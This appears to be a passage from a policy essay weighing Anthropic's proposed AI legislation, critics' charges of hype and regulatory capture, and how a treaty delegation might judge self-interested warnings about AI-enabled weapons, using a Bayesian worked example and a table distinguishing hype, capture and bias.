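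Rules for AI itself caused more trouble. Amodei wrote in a June essay that Anthropic had so far asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and chip export limits, because little more seemed possible. He said recent evidence had changed this, and his main example was the discovery that models could threaten cybersecurity. Biological weapons may matter as much to Anthropic, but outsiders can test claims about hacking more easily.

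*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that a draft AI bill from Anthropic leaked in October and that the backlash put the company on the defensive. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation, which Stanton (2026) summarises in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Under it, developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a powerful new model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for risks including biological ones, and the government could block a model that was too dangerous. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

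Amodei also wanted limits on how fast AI improves. One possible rule would impose a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the period as 60 to 90 days. He also proposed strong controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers.

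Sacks called this plan regulatory capture as well. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine *National Review*, that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. That overlooks the leaders of rivals OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who called for limits on the same day. Their support does not rebut Sacks's charge, however, because a rule that hurts only small companies would suit all the large ones.

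The plan is easier to judge in parts. Testing by outsiders would cost Anthropic money and reduce its control over what the public learns, and it would produce the kind of evidence that treaty bodies lack. The measures against China would directly protect Anthropic's lead, whatever their effect on safety. A foreign delegation could support the testing but reject the measures against China. It would also want to know who the licensed testers were, because a testing company that depends on developers for other contracts would have a reason to please them.

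### From a motive to an exaggeration

Critics charge that AI companies inflate their warnings about weapons, but they rarely set out the full argument. It has three premises: the companies gain by seeming powerful, strict rules burden small companies more than large ones, and the companies choose which results the public sees.

Companies gain by seeming powerful, especially when they are about to sell shares, as Anthropic filed to do in October 2026. But customers mostly pay for help with programming and office work, and a finding that a model may help someone make a weapon adds costs. The company has to run extra filters, which sometimes block legitimate biologists, and make organisations apply for the version without the strictest safeguards. A cautious buyer may choose a rival. Anthropic also says it delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and the model's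 alignment. These sacrifices make the warnings more credible, though only Anthropic knows how much they cost, and a reputation for caution also helps the company in Washington.

American law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in share offering documents, so a company takes a risk if it invents abilities its model does not have. Listing too many dangers is much less risky, because investors seldom sue over a warning that was too gloomy.

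Rumsfeld's point about the burden on chemical companies applies to AI as well, since large developers already have safety teams and lawyers. Amodei's plan covers only the most advanced developers, and Lawfare, an American law and policy site, notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies. The CWC's thresholds spared small chemical firms, so a well-drafted law could do the same for small AI companies. Makers of open-weight models have more reason to worry. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a regulator with the power to block releases would probably be stricter with open models. That could be the right decision and still help Anthropic, so a rule's effect on competitors does not show whether the danger is real.

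The third premise, that companies choose what to publish, is the strongest. Anthropic has withheld biological test results, and outsiders could not check its 2023 warnings to the Senate. But a company can also select results to look safer, and METR found that Anthropic had publicly understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of what Anthropic has published on biology also does little to make the danger look greater. For example, it reported that every participant's plan in the trial behind its 2025 safeguards contained critical failures.

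The premises therefore show that companies have a motive and an opportunity to exaggerate, but not that they did. A delegation still has to decide how much to discount a warning, and some invented numbers may help. Suppose a delegate thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain model is dangerous. A disinterested tester would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it were, and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. After a warning from that tester, the probability of danger is:

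(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

Now suppose the warning comes from a company that gains by alarming people. It would warn 95 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 50 per cent of the time if it were safe:

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.32

The company's self-interest removes most of the warning's force, but the delegate should still be more worried than before. If the company would have issued the warning whether or not the model was dangerous, the probability of danger stays at 20 per cent. It would fall below 20 per cent only if the company were more likely to warn about safe models than dangerous ones, which hardly anyone claims. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from a self-interested warning that there is no danger. The same calculation applies to reassurances, such as the Meta scientist Yann LeCun's statement to the Security Council that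 there was "no evidence" of a significantly greater threat.

### Telling hype, capture and bias apart

Critics often use "hype" and "capture" interchangeably. Both terms tend to obscure the more ordinary problem that honest employees may interpret unclear results in their company's favor.

| Charge | What it means | What would show it | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | A company describes a danger more strongly than its own results support | Internal results or forecasts milder than the public warning | None known for weapons; press versions often go further than the companies |
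| Capture | Rules serve the firms they regulate instead of the public | A law, or its enforcement, that favours some firms without reducing the danger | Proposals and a leaked draft, but no federal law of this kind |
| Bias | Honest staff read unclear results in the direction that suits them | Outsiders with the same data keep reaching a different conclusion | METR's disagreements with Anthropic over AI research; nothing comparable for biology |

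Capture can happen even when every warning is true. Chemical companies helped write the CWC's inspection rules and protected their exports by supporting the treaty, although chemical weapons were a real danger. To find capture, a delegate has to read the rules and watch who enforces them, so the rules must exist first. American legislation on AI has largely stalled, although Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and want to pass some. The leaked bill shows that Anthropic drafts laws, as many companies do. It would become evidence of capture if Congress adopted clauses that helped Anthropic and made nobody safer.

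The charge of hype is a claim about what a company knew when it spoke, so the best evidence would be in its files. Anthropic says it gives its outside testing partners a fuller assessment than it publishes. A partner free to speak could at least report whether the private version was milder or more alarming than the public one. Forecasts are a weaker test. In 2023, Amodei warned that models could supply all the missing steps within two to three years. The forecast date has arrived, but the published trials cannot show whether he was right, partly because his forecast assumed that developers added no safeguards.

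Bias is probably the most common of the three problems, and people can be biased without acting in bad faith. Anthropic has revised its threshold for new biological weapons and changed the pass mark on its DNA-screening test. Each change may have had a good reason, but everyone who decided on them worked for a company with products to release. Their bias could as easily lead them to understate a risk as to exaggerate it, so a delegation that looks only for exaggeration will miss any understatement.

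Outsiders can test for bias without leaked documents or a new law. In the 2025 trial, a consultancy that also worked on Anthropic's other tests graded the participants' plans. Anthropic could give the same plans to a second set of graders, chosen by a government or a treaty body, who had not seen the first marks.
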